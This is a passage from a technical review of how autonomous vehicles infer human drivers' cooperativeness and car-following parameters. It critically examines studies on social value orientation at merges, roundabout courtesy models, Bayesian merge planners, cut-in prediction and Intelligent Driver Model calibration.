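The angle makes a large difference here, but drivers with different angles can behave the same way. A driver with an angle of 31° who minds braking half as much as the prosocial driver also brakes with probability 0.67. The ego car can't tell this relaxed driver from the prosocial one at this merge, and doesn't need to. If waiting reduced the ego car's reward by only 1, the prosocial driver would brake with probability 0.33 and the relaxed one with probability 0.42. The formula also depends on the ego car's reward as the driver sees it, so a driver who thinks the ramp is longer than it is may look selfish despite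 being willing to help.

The model can fail when the angle φ is large. Suppose changing speed by u adds u² to the driver's cost, and the extra distance subtracts ½u² from the ego car's. The driver's combined cost is then (cos φ − ½ sin φ)u². Above about 63°, the coefficient of u² is negative, so a larger change of speed always lowers the combined cost, and the modelled driver brakes or accelerates as hard as the car allows. Calderone and Oishi (2024), in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, derive the general form of this cutoff for two-player games with quadratic costs. They also show that, even below the cutoff, the equilibrium can go to infinity for some combinations of the two players' angles.

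### Ninety-two merges on a Californian motorway

Schwarting and colleagues tested the angle on 92 merges into congested traffic, from the same recordings of US Highway 101 that Huang and colleagues used. They first learned the drivers' reward functions from those recordings with IRL. For each candidate angle, their method then solves a game for a Nash equilibrium, which predicts a path for each car. An angle receives more probability the closer its predicted path is to the driver's actual path.

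| How the model predicts the drivers | Squared position error, relative to the first row |
|---|---|
| Each driver plans around others who simply keep their lanes | 1.000 |
| Game in which everyone is egoistic | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each encounter | 0.821 |
| Game with an angle updated during the encounter | 0.753 |

The abstract's 25% reduction in error compares the last row with the first, so it includes the benefit of modelling the interaction as a game. Estimating the angle reduced the error by about 20% compared with the egoistic game. These are squared errors, and in distance the two reductions are about 13% and 11%. This is a modest but real improvement in predicting recorded human drivers, which few of the game-based methods have demonstrated.

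The updated angle did better than the best fixed angle, which suggests that drivers' cooperativeness changed during a merge. In one merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe, the driver on the main road looked egoistic after two seconds and left too small a gap to merge into. By five seconds, this driver had dropped back and the estimate had become prosocial. Once the other car had merged, the driver closed up again and the estimate returned to egoistic.

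An angle that follows the driver's movements this closely reflects the current manoeuvre more than the driver's character. It may also come too late to be of much use, because the estimate turned prosocial as the driver dropped back, which a car would also have detected by just measuring the gap. The estimate would have to change before the gap does to help the ego car decide, and the position errors don't show whether it did.

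The estimate also came late in a simulated merge where the other driver's true angle was 80°. While the cars were far apart, it was inaccurate and very uncertain. It converged quickly once the ego car neared the end of its lane and the two cars began to affect each other, then drifted away again after the merge. Schwarting and colleagues note that the angle can be estimated only while the interaction has a real effect on both cars. On a ramp, the ego car therefore gets its best evidence when it has little road left.

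Before then, the ego car has to rely on how common each kind of driver is. Schwarting and colleagues cite psychological studies in which about half of people are prosocial and about 40% are individualistic, or egoistic. If those two groups made up all the traffic in the example above, a driver would brake a little over 40% of the time, which is close to the least informative forecast possible. It's also uncertain whether people who share rewards generously in an experiment drive generously at 100 km/h.

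In the motorway data, merging drivers were more often competitive than the drivers around them (P < 0.002). Schwarting and colleagues suggest that an autonomous car could also act more competitively when it merges. But a merging driver is about to run out of lane and may have no polite option. Unless the learned reward fully captures that pressure, the estimated angle will be too low, and a driver who had to push in will be classed as competitive.

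### Courtesy and confidence at roundabouts

Wang and colleagues define a considerate driver as one who tries to leave the other person's plans undisturbed, rather than one who tries to raise that person's reward. Their model weighs this courtesy against self-interest and confidence, and treats the driver as a leader to whom the other car responds.

The self-interest reward is the driver's expected efficiency, comfort and safety, averaged over the other car's likely responses. The courtesy reward compares two probability distributions over the other car's actions, P₀ with the road to itself and P₁ with the driver present:

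courtesy = exp(−D), where D = Σ P₀(u) log [P₀(u) / P₁(u)]

D is zero if the driver's presence changes nothing. The third reward measures how predictable the other car becomes. With p₁ and p₂ for the probabilities of its two most likely actions,

confidence = exp(p₁ − p₂)

In the merge example, the considerate driver on an otherwise empty road brakes, holds speed and accelerates with probabilities 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51. If a second car pulls out, these become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Pulling out therefore has a courtesy reward of 0.49, compared with 1 for staying out of the way. But its confidence reward is higher, at 1.52 instead of 1.22, because the considerate driver's reaction is easier to predict than their choice on the empty road.

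A courteous driver in this sense leaves room for the other car, which can mean speeding up as well as giving way. Wang and colleagues simulated a car entering a roundabout under each reward alone. The courteous car braked when it was behind or level with the other car, and sped up when it was ahead. The confident car slowed down to block the other car when it was ahead, and chased it when it was behind. Over all the encounters, the courteous car kept an average distance of 10.3 metres and resolved the conflict in 4.4 seconds, compared with 8.7 metres and 4.6 seconds for the self-interested car and 5.7 metres and 5.2 seconds for the confident one. An ego car that identifies a main-road driver as courteous should therefore predict that the driver will drop back if behind or level with it, and speed up if ahead.

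Wang and colleagues then estimated the reward weights of real drivers in 219 pairs of cars at three roundabouts, two American and one German. In each pair, one car was entering the roundabout and the other was already inside. For entering drivers, the table gives the share of time each reward had the largest weight. The German figure for self-interest is 100% minus the two published shares.

| Roundabout | Sign at entrance | Pairs | Self-interest | Courtesy | Confidence |
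|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First American | Stop | 168 | 27% | 49% | 23% |
| Second American | Yield | 25 | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| German | Yield | 26 | 35% | 14% | 51% |

The 49% is weaker evidence of courtesy than it looks. A stop sign obliges everyone to halt, but the model has no feature for traffic rules, so it can explain a full stop only by the driver's motives. Courtesy was much lower where the sign required drivers only to yield. More surprisingly, drivers inside the first roundabout were courteous 43% of the time even though they had priority. Wang and colleagues attribute this to drivers who hurried out so that others could enter sooner, but drivers who were just in a hurry would have moved in much the same way.

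The comparison between countries uses about 25 pairs at each site. If every driver had kept to a single motive, the 17-point difference in courtesy would be about one and a half times its standard error, too little to rule out chance. Some drivers switch motives, which makes the shares somewhat more precise, but the comparison includes only one roundabout with a yield sign per country. A tighter bend or heavier traffic at one of them could produce the same difference as national culture.

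Wang and colleagues conclude that planners shouldn't expect frequent switches, because most drivers switched their dominant motive no more than three times. However, the simulated encounters at the first roundabout lasted only about five seconds, so three switches would mean a new motive roughly every second. Either drivers change motives that quickly, or the estimate is responding to small changes in speed.

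### What the error reductions are worth

Online estimation reduced squared error by at most about 19% for entering drivers and 3% for drivers inside, and the errors were small to begin with. For entering drivers, the self-interest model had a mean squared error of 0.112 after one second. If the unit is square metres, as seems likely, online estimation reduced the typical position error from about 33 to 30 centimetres.

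A gain of three centimetres won't change anyone's decision to merge. The gain grew with the horizon, from 7% at 0.3 seconds to 13% at half a second and 19% at one second, so it might be larger over the several seconds a merge takes, but Wang and colleagues didn't test horizons longer than one second.

They also report much larger reductions, of about 60% for courteous drivers and 53% for confident ones. But the inference itself selected the encounters behind these figures, since they include only those in which the estimated weight on one motive exceeded 0.9 for at least half the time. An encounter counted as courteous because courtesy explained the driver's movements unusually well, so a model that includes courtesy was bound to do better than one that doesn't. The ego car can't select encounters this way in advance, because it needs most of the encounter to find out whether the driver belongs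 to the group.

Within the selected cases, a simpler model that assumed pure courtesy from the start reduced the error by 69%, compared with 60% for the estimated weights, and one that assumed pure confidence reduced it by 61%, compared with 53%. Online estimation thus achieved nearly nine-tenths of the error reduction that came from knowing the driver's motive beforehand. That's a respectable result for a few seconds of data, but it applies to drivers with a single clear motive, which is the easiest kind to infer.

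### Merging before the ramp ends

Stopping on a motorway ramp to wait for a better gap can be dangerous. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a planner for motorway merges that separates a driver's personal goals from their attitude to others. The personal reward is a weighted sum of headway, progress and steady driving. The driver's social type sets the weights on their own reward and their neighbours' average reward, respectively: 0 and 1 for an altruist, ½ and ½ for a prosocial driver, 1 and 0 for an egoist, and ½ and −½ for a competitor.

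Li and colleagues allow seven sets of personal weights. These don't matter for an altruist, so there are 3 × 7 + 1 = 22 kinds of driver. The ego car gives each kind the same probability at first and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. For each kind, it considers up to 225 six-second trajectories. It calculates the probability that the driver would choose each trajectory and the probability that the trajectory's first step, plus some random disturbance, would produce the observed movement. It multiplies the two and sums the products over all trajectories to get the likelihood.

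As printed, the reward can make a modelled competitor prefer crashing to driving on safely. A collision sets both drivers' personal rewards to zero, so the competitor's total reward is 0. If driving on safely would give the competitor a personal reward of 0.3 and the other driver 0.8, the competitor's total reward would be ½ × 0.3 − ½ × 0.8 = −0.25. A reimplementation should include a large penalty for collisions outside the social weighting.

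Scoring every trajectory for every kind of driver is slow, so Li and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the model's choice probabilities. They took 183,679 traffic situations from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, calculated the model's probabilities for a driver of a given kind in each, and trained the network on most of these examples. In situations not used for training, the network's probabilities were usually close to the model's. Because the network was trained to match the model and not the recorded drivers' behaviour, it reproduces any mistakes the model makes about people.

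To test the formula on people, Li and colleagues predicted 6,774 recorded trajectories after watching each driver for between 1 and 18 seconds. The mean error was below 4 metres for forecasts of up to nine seconds. Longer observation reduced both the spread of the errors and the largest errors. Four metres is less than a car's length, but each figure is an average over the whole forecast, and errors grow with time, so the error at the end must be larger. Li and colleagues also didn't compare the formula with a simple rule such as constant speed, which does well on a motorway because most cars' motion changes little. Since only three of the 60 recordings include a ramp, the average is weak evidence of how well the formula predicts drivers who had to decide whether to let someone in.

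The planner uses its whole belief about the other driver to score each of the ego car's possible trajectories. It averages the car's progress over all 22 kinds of driver and everything each might do, counting a collision as no progress. It also discards any trajectory with more than a 50% chance of collision. Li and colleagues describe this as a probabilistic safety guarantee, but a trajectory with a 40% chance of collision would remain a candidate, at a reduced score.

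In one simulated merge with an altruistic driver, the ego car slowed and began to move over behind the driver, who also slowed to make room. The ego car's belief shifted to "altruistic", and it abandoned the manoeuvre, sped up and merged in front. Li and colleagues describe the first attempt as a test of the driver's intention, although the planner is not explicitly rewarded for gaining information.

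*Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023), an earlier paper by the same team, compares a simpler version of the planner, which distinguishes 22 kinds of driver, with one that classifies each driver as a leader or a follower. In the simulated traffic, one driver moved to the inner lane to gain headway. This fitted neither label, so the leader-follower planner kept giving both equal probability, slowed down and merged later. The 22-type planner inferred that the driver cared about headway and merged into the gap. The example illustrates how considering more motives can help, but it is a single encounter, and the simulated drivers followed exactly the model that the 22-type planner assumed.

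### What replayed traffic cannot show

For a test in recorded traffic, Li and colleagues found 75 cars in highD that joined the motorway from a ramp. They replaced each one with a virtual ego car that started from the same position and speed, while all the other cars moved as recorded. The ego car merged without a collision every time. The merge took less than five seconds in 64 cases and was generally faster than the human driver's, partly because the planner completes a lane change in four seconds, whereas most drivers in the recordings take four to six.

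The other cars in a replay can't respond to the ego car. If the ego car pulls out in front of a driver who would have braked, the recorded car drives straight through it, which makes the test too harsh. The test can also be too lenient, which is a more serious error for a study of giving way. A driver who would have accelerated to shut out the ego car doesn't do so in the replay, because the recording only shows how that driver responded to someone else.

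The ego car can even benefit from a favour meant for the human it replaced. In one example from Li and colleagues, a driver on the motorway changes lanes to help a merging car. The virtual ego car detects the lane change and moves into the space. But the driver was making room for the person on the ramp, and the replay doesn't show whether they would have done the same for a car that approached faster or later. A perfect score therefore shows that the ego car can find and use gaps in realistic traffic, but not that it can tell who would open one.

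Simulated drivers can respond, so Li and colleagues ran 200 further merges in the driving simulator Carla, 50 at each of four probabilities that a motorway driver would yield. All 200 succeeded, so the true failure rate in this kind of traffic is probably below about 1.5%. Most merges took under nine seconds, and they were quicker on average when more drivers yielded. The ego car succeeded even in the 50 merges where nobody was willing to yield, so recognising cooperative drivers evidently wasn't necessary for success. Without a version of the planner that ignores the belief, we can't tell how much the inference contributed.

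### Predicting yes or no

Position errors and completed merges only indirectly measure how well a method predicts whether a particular driver will yield. Some recent methods predict yielding directly. Wang, Jin and colleagues estimate the probability that the driver behind in the next lane intends to yield rather than pass. Their Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, combines the relative distance, speed and acceleration of the two cars with the driver's social value orientation. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then uses this probability to decide whether to change lanes. They report that its lane changes on a simulated motorway were safer and more efficient than those of existing methods.

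Their measure of social value orientation is questionable, however. They calculate the angle as

φ = arctan(distance covered by the ego car / distance covered by the other car)

over the same short interval. If the ego car does 20 m/s and the other driver 25 m/s, the angle is 39°. If both do 20 m/s, it is 45°, so any two drivers who travel at the same speed count as prosocial, even if neither has noticed the other. The angle is really a ratio of speeds. It may well help to predict yielding, since a driver who is making room slows down, but it adds little to the relative speed that the network already has, and it isn't evidence about what the driver wants.

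Wang, Jin and colleagues also cite an earlier neural network that identified yielding intentions with more than 99% accuracy. It used data sent directly between vehicles, a technology they consider too immature to rely on. In ordinary traffic, an ego car has to rely on its own sensors.

*Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) gives a better idea of how hard that is. It studies cut-ins, in which a driver takes a small gap without waiting for anyone to offer it. Song selected situations from highD in which a driver was alongside a gap of 1 to 4.5 seconds in the next lane and the two cars' speeds differed by roughly 1 to 9 m/s. A situation counted as a cut-in if the driver completed a lane change within the next three seconds, and as a stay otherwise. Cut-ins made up 21.5% of the samples.

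Song models the encounter as a game between the driver who may cut in and the driver behind the gap, who may yield or maintain speed. The solution is a quantal response equilibrium, in which each driver favors better options but sometimes chooses worse ones, and takes the other's choice probabilities into account. The reward weights come from IRL. The base model uses only the current situation, the enhanced model adds indicators such as "dangerous gap", and the advanced model adds the recent history of the encounter. A hybrid model adds short simulations with the Intelligent Driver Model. The benchmark is an earlier game whose rewards come from standard traffic formulas. In the table, precision is the share of predicted cut-ins that happened, and recall is the share of actual cut-ins that the model predicted.

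| Model | Accuracy | Precision for cut-ins | Recall for cut-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict "stay" | 78.5% | none predicted | 0% |
| Benchmark | 59.8% | 4.4% | 39.0% |
| Base | 75.1% | 46.7% | 33.4% |
| Enhanced | 76.4% | 51.0% | 24.0% |
| Advanced | 72.1% | 42.0% | 49.0% |
| Hybrid | 66.4% | 5.3% | 26.0% |

Always predicting "stay" would be more accurate than any of the models. Song reasonably argues that a model that never predicts a cut-in is useless, however accurate. But the best precision (51%) and the best recall (49%) come from different models. The enhanced model misses three out of four cut-ins. The advanced model misses about half, and more than half of its warnings are false.

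A warning from the advanced model is somewhat informative, since it multiplies the odds of a cut-in by about 2.9, which raises the probability from 21.5% to a little over 40%. In the merge example, a single acceleration multiplied the odds that the driver was hurried by 7.4. Real drivers are much harder to read than the invented ones, even for a model with 33 parameters and a record of the last half second.

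The comparison with the benchmark is less trustworthy. Song reports that the enhanced model's precision is more than 11 times as high as the benchmark's. However, if 21.5% of the test samples are cut-ins, the benchmark's figures for recognising cut-ins and stays imply a precision of about 29%, not the reported 4.4%. Learned rewards would then less than double the precision. The same calculation gives the hybrid model a precision of about 38%, not the reported 5.3%, so it may not have done as badly as it seems.

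The game also affects the forecasts less than the paper's title suggests. In the base, enhanced and advanced models, Song gives cutting in the same value U whether or not the other driver yields. If P is the probability of yielding, the expected value of cutting in is PU + (1 − P)U = U, which doesn't depend on P. The forecast is then an ordinary noisily rational choice by one driver, unaffected by how the driver behind reacts. These models leave out drivers who cut in only because they expect the other to brake, which is what makes a cut-in competitive.

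Song allowed no weight above 2 when fitting the model. The learned weights on safety when cutting in, and on comfort and efficiency when staying, are all 2.000. Song interprets the weights as drivers' priorities, but these three would evidently have been larger without the limit, so their values reflect the limit and their equality is not evidence about drivers' priorities.

An ego car would also have to correct the predicted probabilities before using them. Because cut-ins are rare, Song's training procedure penalises a missed cut-in more than a false alarm, which makes the model's probabilities higher than the actual frequencies. That suits a warning system, where a false alarm does little harm. But a planner that weighed the uncorrected probabilities against the drawbacks of braking would slow down for many drivers who did not intend to move over.

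## What can be inferred about a driver who is following another car?

Following another car is simpler than merging. The driver mainly decides how hard to accelerate or brake, and may stay behind the same car for minutes, which gives the ego car much more evidence about the driver's preferences. Such evidence is also useful at a merge. Before the ego car pulls into a gap, it can observe how closely the driver behind that gap follows the car ahead. After merging, it has to predict how that driver will react when the ego car brakes.

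The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000, gives a follower's acceleration as

a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

The ego car can measure the follower's speed v, the gap s to the car in front and the speed Δv at which the gap is closing. Five other quantities are hidden and differ between drivers. The desired speed v₀ is how fast the driver goes on an empty road, and the maximum acceleration a is how quickly they pull away from a standstill. The jam distance s₀ is the gap they leave in stationary traffic, and the time gap T adds to it in proportion to speed. The comfortable deceleration b determines how early they brake for a slower car. Together these give the desired gap s\*, and the driver brakes if the real gap is much smaller.

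*Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2025) attributes the formula's wide use to how easy it is to analyse and interpret. The paper gives the example of a study that used fitted parameters to distinguish automated from human-driven cars in recordings by Waymo, the robotaxi company.

Suppose a driver is doing 25 m/s (90 km/h), 35 metres behind a car at the same speed. Sunberg and colleagues used the parameters in the table for aggressive and timid drivers in their simulated lane changes.

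| | Aggressive driver | Timid driver |
|---|---|---|
| Desired speed v₀ (m/s) | 38.9 | 27.8 |
| Time gap T (s) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Jam distance s₀ (m) | 0 | 4 |
| Maximum acceleration a (m/s²) | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Speed term (v/v₀)⁴ | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Desired gap s\* (m) | 25 | 54 |
| Gap term (s\*/s)² | 0.51 | 2.38 |
| Resulting acceleration (m/s²) | 0.64 | −1.63 |

The aggressive driver's gap is 10 metres longer than desired, so this driver speeds up, while the timid driver is 19 metres too close and brakes. Their comfortable decelerations b, 3.0 and 1.0 m/s², have no effect here because b matters only when a driver's speed differs from that of the car in front. If the car in front were 5 m/s slower, the aggressive driver would brake at 2.5 m/s² and the timid one at 9.7 m/s², close to the limit of tyres on a dry road. The parameter names can therefore mislead, since a driver with a "comfortable"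 deceleration of 1.0 m/s² can still make an emergency stop.

### Rule or reward

IDM is a policy, not a reward function, so the ego car can test a guess about a driver by evaluating one formula, without solving a planning problem or a game. But the only other car in the formula is the one directly ahead, so IDM can't predict whether a driver will make room for a car on a ramp. A reward function can cover that case with an extra feature.

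For inference, the difference matters less. Bayes' rule needs only the probability of the observed action under each candidate θ, and θ can hold IDM parameters as easily as reward weights. The usual way to get probabilities from IDM is to add random noise with standard deviation σ to its acceleration:

P(u | x, θ) ∝ exp(−(u − u_IDM)² / 2σ²)

This has the same form as the noisily rational rule, with the negative squared distance from the IDM acceleration as the reward and 1/(2σ²) as β.

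If the driver in the example holds speed, the observed acceleration is zero. With σ = 1 m/s², this favours the aggressive driver over the timid one by about 3 to 1. With σ = 0.3 m/s², the ratio is more than 250,000 to 1, which is more confidence than a single moment of driving can justify. Yet the smaller value is realistic. Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model*, estimated 0.31 m/s² when they fitted one set of parameters to all the car drivers in their sample.

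### What each traffic situation reveals

Suppose a driver follows another car at 25 m/s and keeps a steady 48-metre gap. With a jam distance of 2 metres, this driver could have a desired speed of 33.3 m/s and a time gap of 1.5 s, or a desired speed of 27.8 m/s and a time gap of 1.05 s. In IDM, a driver who is already close to their desired speed has little reason to close the gap, so a long gap can result from either a low desired speed or a long time gap. If traffic slows to 10 m/s, the first pair of values predicts a gap of 17 metres and the second a gap of 13 metres. The ego car therefore has to observe the driver at more than one speed to tell the two pairs apart.

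According to Zhang and Sun, free driving reveals a driver's desired speed, steady following reveals the jam distance and time gap, free acceleration reveals the maximum acceleration, and braking towards a slower vehicle reveals the comfortable deceleration. They tested this on 20 pairs of vehicles from highD, a set of German motorway recordings. Each pair was recorded for more than 50 seconds, mostly in stop-and-go traffic. They fitted the model to each driver separately or to all drivers together, using a population distribution to describe how drivers vary, and treated the model's errors as independent or as correlated over time. The table shows the average estimates for one lorry driver.

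| Fitting method | Desired speed (m/s) | Time gap (s) | Jam distance (m) | Maximum acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With population, independent errors | 30.2 | 1.68 | 2.8 | 0.29 |
| Separately, independent errors | 16.8 | 1.80 | 1.9 | 0.59 |
| With population, correlated errors | 21.5 | 1.73 | 2.7 | 0.41 |
| Separately, correlated errors | 17.7 | 1.87 | 1.7 | 0.65 |

All four rows describe the same minute or so of driving. The time gap varies by 11%, but the highest desired speed is 1.8 times the lowest. At 5 m/s the speed term is below 0.01 for any of these desired speeds, so the recording contains almost no evidence about them and the estimates depend largely on the prior. This doesn't matter while the jam lasts, but once it clears, the lorry is predicted to speed up to about 60 km/h under one estimate and almost 110 km/h under another.

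Sunberg and colleagues had the opposite difficulty. In free-flowing traffic, they could easily infer a driver's desired speed but not how the driver reacts to other cars. An ego car should therefore expect to learn different things about drivers in different traffic, and keep a wide belief about whatever it can't infer from the current traffic.

Some recent work avoids the problem by estimating fewer parameters. *Direct Data-driven Predictive Control* (2026) lets only the time gap, calibrated on American traffic recordings, differ between drivers and keeps the other parameters constant. Zhang and Sun's results support that choice for dense traffic. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) estimates desired speed, time gap and jam distance, but with a fast approximation that treats the uncertainty in each parameter as independent of the others. Zhang and Sun found strong correlations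 between parameters. For example, jam distance and time gap are negatively correlated because a longer jam distance can make up for a shorter time gap. Independent draws can combine a long jam distance with a long time gap, producing a driver who stays further back than anyone in the data.

### Five seconds of evidence

According to *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (2022), estimation from stored recordings can use unlimited data and computing time but usually does not capture the individual driver, whereas online estimation does, but with little data or computing time. In *Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction* (2020), Bhattacharyya, Senanayake and colleagues used a particle filter to estimate each driver's parameters from five seconds of motion. They estimated only the desired speed and the noise σ, and kept the other parameters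 at standard values, including a time gap of 1 s and a jam distance of 2 m.

They tested the filter on 15 scenes from US Highway 101 and 15 from highD, with 20 simulated cars in each. The table shows position errors after five seconds.

| Model | Error, US 101 (m) | Error, highD (m) | Collisions, US 101 | Collisions, highD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM with particle filter | 5.90 | 8.02 | 0 | 0 |
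| Constant speed | 6.24 | 2.42 | 113 | 0 |
| IDM, one fit for everyone | 7.34 | 35.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation learning | 10.42 | 13.63 | 53 | 15 |
| Constant acceleration of 1 m/s² | 12.64 | 11.01 | 119 | 27 |
| IDM with standard values | 27.78 | 18.30 | 0 | 0 |

Assuming that every car keeps its current speed gave by far the most accurate predictions on the German motorway. On the more congested American one, the filter's error was 0.34 metres smaller, which is little compared with the variation of about 2 metres between scenes. But the constant-speed assumption makes predicted cars drive through each other in dense traffic, so an ego car couldn't safely plan with it there. IDM's formula avoids collisions by design, so their absence from its predictions isn't evidence of accuracy.

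Bhattacharyya and colleagues suspect that the fixed time gap and jam distance caused the poor German result, and the formula supports this. At 25 m/s, the standard values give a desired gap of 27 metres, so a modelled car following at 20 metres brakes at 2.5 m/s² or more, however high its desired speed is. The filter therefore can't represent a driver who is content to follow that closely. The single fit for everyone fails instead because its desired speed is 17.8 m/s, so a car doing 30 m/s on an empty road would brake at 5.3 m/s².

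The test may also have been easier than a real forecast. The paper describes no separate stretch of driving for evaluation, so the simulations may cover the same five seconds that the filter was fitted to. If so, assuming constant speed worked better on highD than the fitted model, even though it used only the starting speed and the model had used data from the period being predicted. Filtering the 20 cars took 30 seconds, or 1.5 seconds per car. That is too slow for a whole scene, but an ego car could filter its three nearest neighbours in real time. The printed equation of motion leaves out the distance that a car covers at its current speed, so a reimplementation has to correct it.

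In a follow-up, *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering*, Bhattacharyya, Jung and colleagues (2021) pooled the particles of all drivers after each pass through the data and started the next pass from that pool, which gave the filter a starting belief based on real drivers.

The follow-up also models merging, with a cooperation parameter that ranges from 0 for a driver who ignores merging cars to 1 for one who yields. The filtered model reproduced recorded merges more closely than three rule-based alternatives. The inequality in the printed rule is probably reversed, because it makes a fully cooperative driver yield to a car that would reach the merge point later and ignore one that would get there first.

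The researchers then showed 21 people ten videos each and asked whether the driving was real or simulated. The viewers were right 55.7% of the time, close enough to 50% that they may have been guessing. The simulated traffic evidently looks natural, but a viewer can't judge whether a simulated car drives like the particular person it is meant to represent.

### Errors that last for seconds

IDM's errors also tend to last several seconds, partly because sensor and modelling errors accumulate, as *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (2026) points out. Zhang and Sun represent this with a Gaussian process in which errors t seconds apart have a correlation of exp(−t²/2ℓ²). They estimated ℓ at about 1.5 seconds, which gives a correlation of 0.61 after 1.5 seconds and 0.01 after 4.5, and they conclude from this that about five seconds of past driving are relevant. However, they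 cut the recordings into four-second segments to save computing time and treated the segments as independent, so their analysis could not detect longer-lasting correlations.

Zhang, Wang and Sun (2023), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models via Bayesian Dynamic Regression*, instead predict each error from the previous ones:

εₜ = ρ₁εₜ₋₁ + ρ₂εₜ₋₂ + … + new noise

On highD they found that errors in predicted acceleration were positively correlated for up to five seconds and negatively correlated between five and ten, so a driver who has accelerated more than expected tends to accelerate less than expected a little later. Part of this reversal may come from the fitting. If parameters are fitted to each driver separately, that driver's errors must roughly cancel over a recording of about a minute, so a run of positive errors requires negative ones elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues still found a clear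 positive correlation after five seconds, so how long the correlation lasts seems to depend on the data and the model.

How errors are modelled strongly affects the ego car's inferences. Suppose one candidate set of parameters predicts a driver's acceleration exactly, while another is wrong by 0.3 m/s² in every frame for five seconds, at five frames a second. If errors are independent, with the σ of 0.24 m/s² that the 2023 study estimated, the evidence favours the exact candidate by about 300 million to 1. The version with one previous error has ρ₁ = 0.989 and new noise of 0.019 m/s². The first error of 0.3 still counts against the second candidate, but each later error is almost the value predicted from the one before, so it adds little evidence and the total is only about 22 to 1. The exact candidate is still the better guess, but the ego car continues to give the other some weight.

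The population averages also change when the model includes five previous errors instead of none. The average desired speed rises from 21.1 to 27.1 m/s, the time gap from 0.95 to 1.24 s and the comfortable deceleration from 1.5 to 3.4 m/s². Data alone can't fully separate a driver's preferences from lasting deviations, so the split depends partly on the researchers' choice of strong priors, which make IDM explain as much as possible.

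In five-second simulations, the average error in the gap fell from 0.60 to 0.43 metres. These errors are far lower than Bhattacharyya and colleagues' 6 to 8 metres, but the task was much easier because the simulation received the leading vehicle's actual path and the parameters came from long recordings of the same drivers.

The study also used the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with what happened and penalises a spread that is too wide or too narrow. For the gap, this score improved from 0.39 to 0.22 metres. Modelling the errors as correlated therefore improved the estimate of uncertainty as well as the best guess.

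### A new reward every three seconds

Ozkan, Rocque and Ma (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning*, use a distribution of rewards to model how a driver follows another car. They point out that Sun and colleagues let rewards differ between drivers but give each driver a single fixed reward. Their method lets one driver's reward vary from moment to moment. It divides driving into steady following, unsteady following and free motion, and uses a different set of features for each.

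| Feature | What it adds to the cost | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Squared acceleration | Everywhere |
| Desired speed | Squared difference from the leader's highest recent speed | Everywhere |
| Relative speed | Squared difference from the leader's current speed | Steady and unsteady following |
| Following gap | Squared difference from a desired gap | Steady following |
| Safety gap | Squared difference from 5 m | Unsteady following |
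| Free-motion gap | exp(−gap) | Free motion |

The method cuts the recordings into three-second segments and learns one set of weights for each. It starts with all weights at 1, computes the lowest-cost path for each second of the segment, and compares that path's average features with the driver's. If the driver accelerated and braked more than the computed path does, the method lowers the weight on acceleration. The weights settled after about 30 rounds. Doubling all of them would leave the lowest-cost path unchanged, so only their relative sizes matter, unlike in Levine and Koltun's method.

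Two of the features contribute less than they seem to. Free motion requires an average gap of at least 35 metres, where exp(−gap) is below 10⁻¹⁵, so its weight can't be inferred from the data. The desired gap in steady following is 5 metres plus the driver's speed times a time headway, which comes directly from the recording. The learned weight therefore measures how strictly the driver keeps to the headway, not its length. If the test runs also took the headway from the recording, the model was given part of the behaviour it was supposed to predict.

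Ozkan and colleagues then use a copula to fit a joint distribution to the weights from all segments of the same kind. A copula separates how each weight varies on its own from how the weights vary together. If half the segments had weights of (1, 3) and the other half (3, 1), drawing the two weights independently would produce (1, 1) or (3, 3) half the time, although no segment had those weights. A copula can preserve the link between high values of one weight and low values of the other. To simulate the driver, the method draws a random set of weights for each segment and passes it to MPC, which computes the acceleration.

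The data came from a driving simulator. The paper attributes all 270 trajectories to "the driver", apparently one person who followed a car through nine speed profiles 30 times each. For each profile, 25 runs were used for training and five for testing. The error in speed was 1.43 m/s, compared with 1.88 m/s for an earlier method that learned a single reward, and the error in acceleration was 0.56 m/s², compared with 0.77 m/s². The errors were therefore 24% and 27% lower, but the method was tested only on new runs of speed profiles that were already in the training data.

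The scores also compare average trajectories, which is a poor test of whether the method captures the variety in driving that it is supposed to. If a driver speeds up in half the runs and slows down in the other half, the average run has a steady speed, and a model that always predicts steady speed would get a perfect score. Averaging 50 simulated runs also smooths out their errors, an advantage the single-reward method doesn't have. The ranked probability score would be a fairer test.

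The learned spread may be too wide, because three seconds of driving give an imprecise estimate of three or four weights, and the copula treats this imprecision as real changes in the driver's preferences. The simulated driver can also be patient in one segment and impatient in the next, because each draw is independent of the one before. Ideally, an ego car behind or ahead of a real driver would use the last few segments to predict the next one, but the method draws the weights at random and never updates them from what the driver has just done. The distribution could, however, serve as the starting belief for a particle filter.

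### Updating during the drive

Kong and colleagues' network infers a probability distribution over a driver's IDM parameters from 15 seconds of car-following data. They present it as a way to calibrate models from recordings, but an ego car followed by the same driver for a minute could run it repeatedly on the latest 15 seconds of data.

*GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) applies Bayes' rule at every planning step, using the other driver's acceleration, which it calculates from the change in their measured speed. IDM with added noise could supply the likelihood for a follower.

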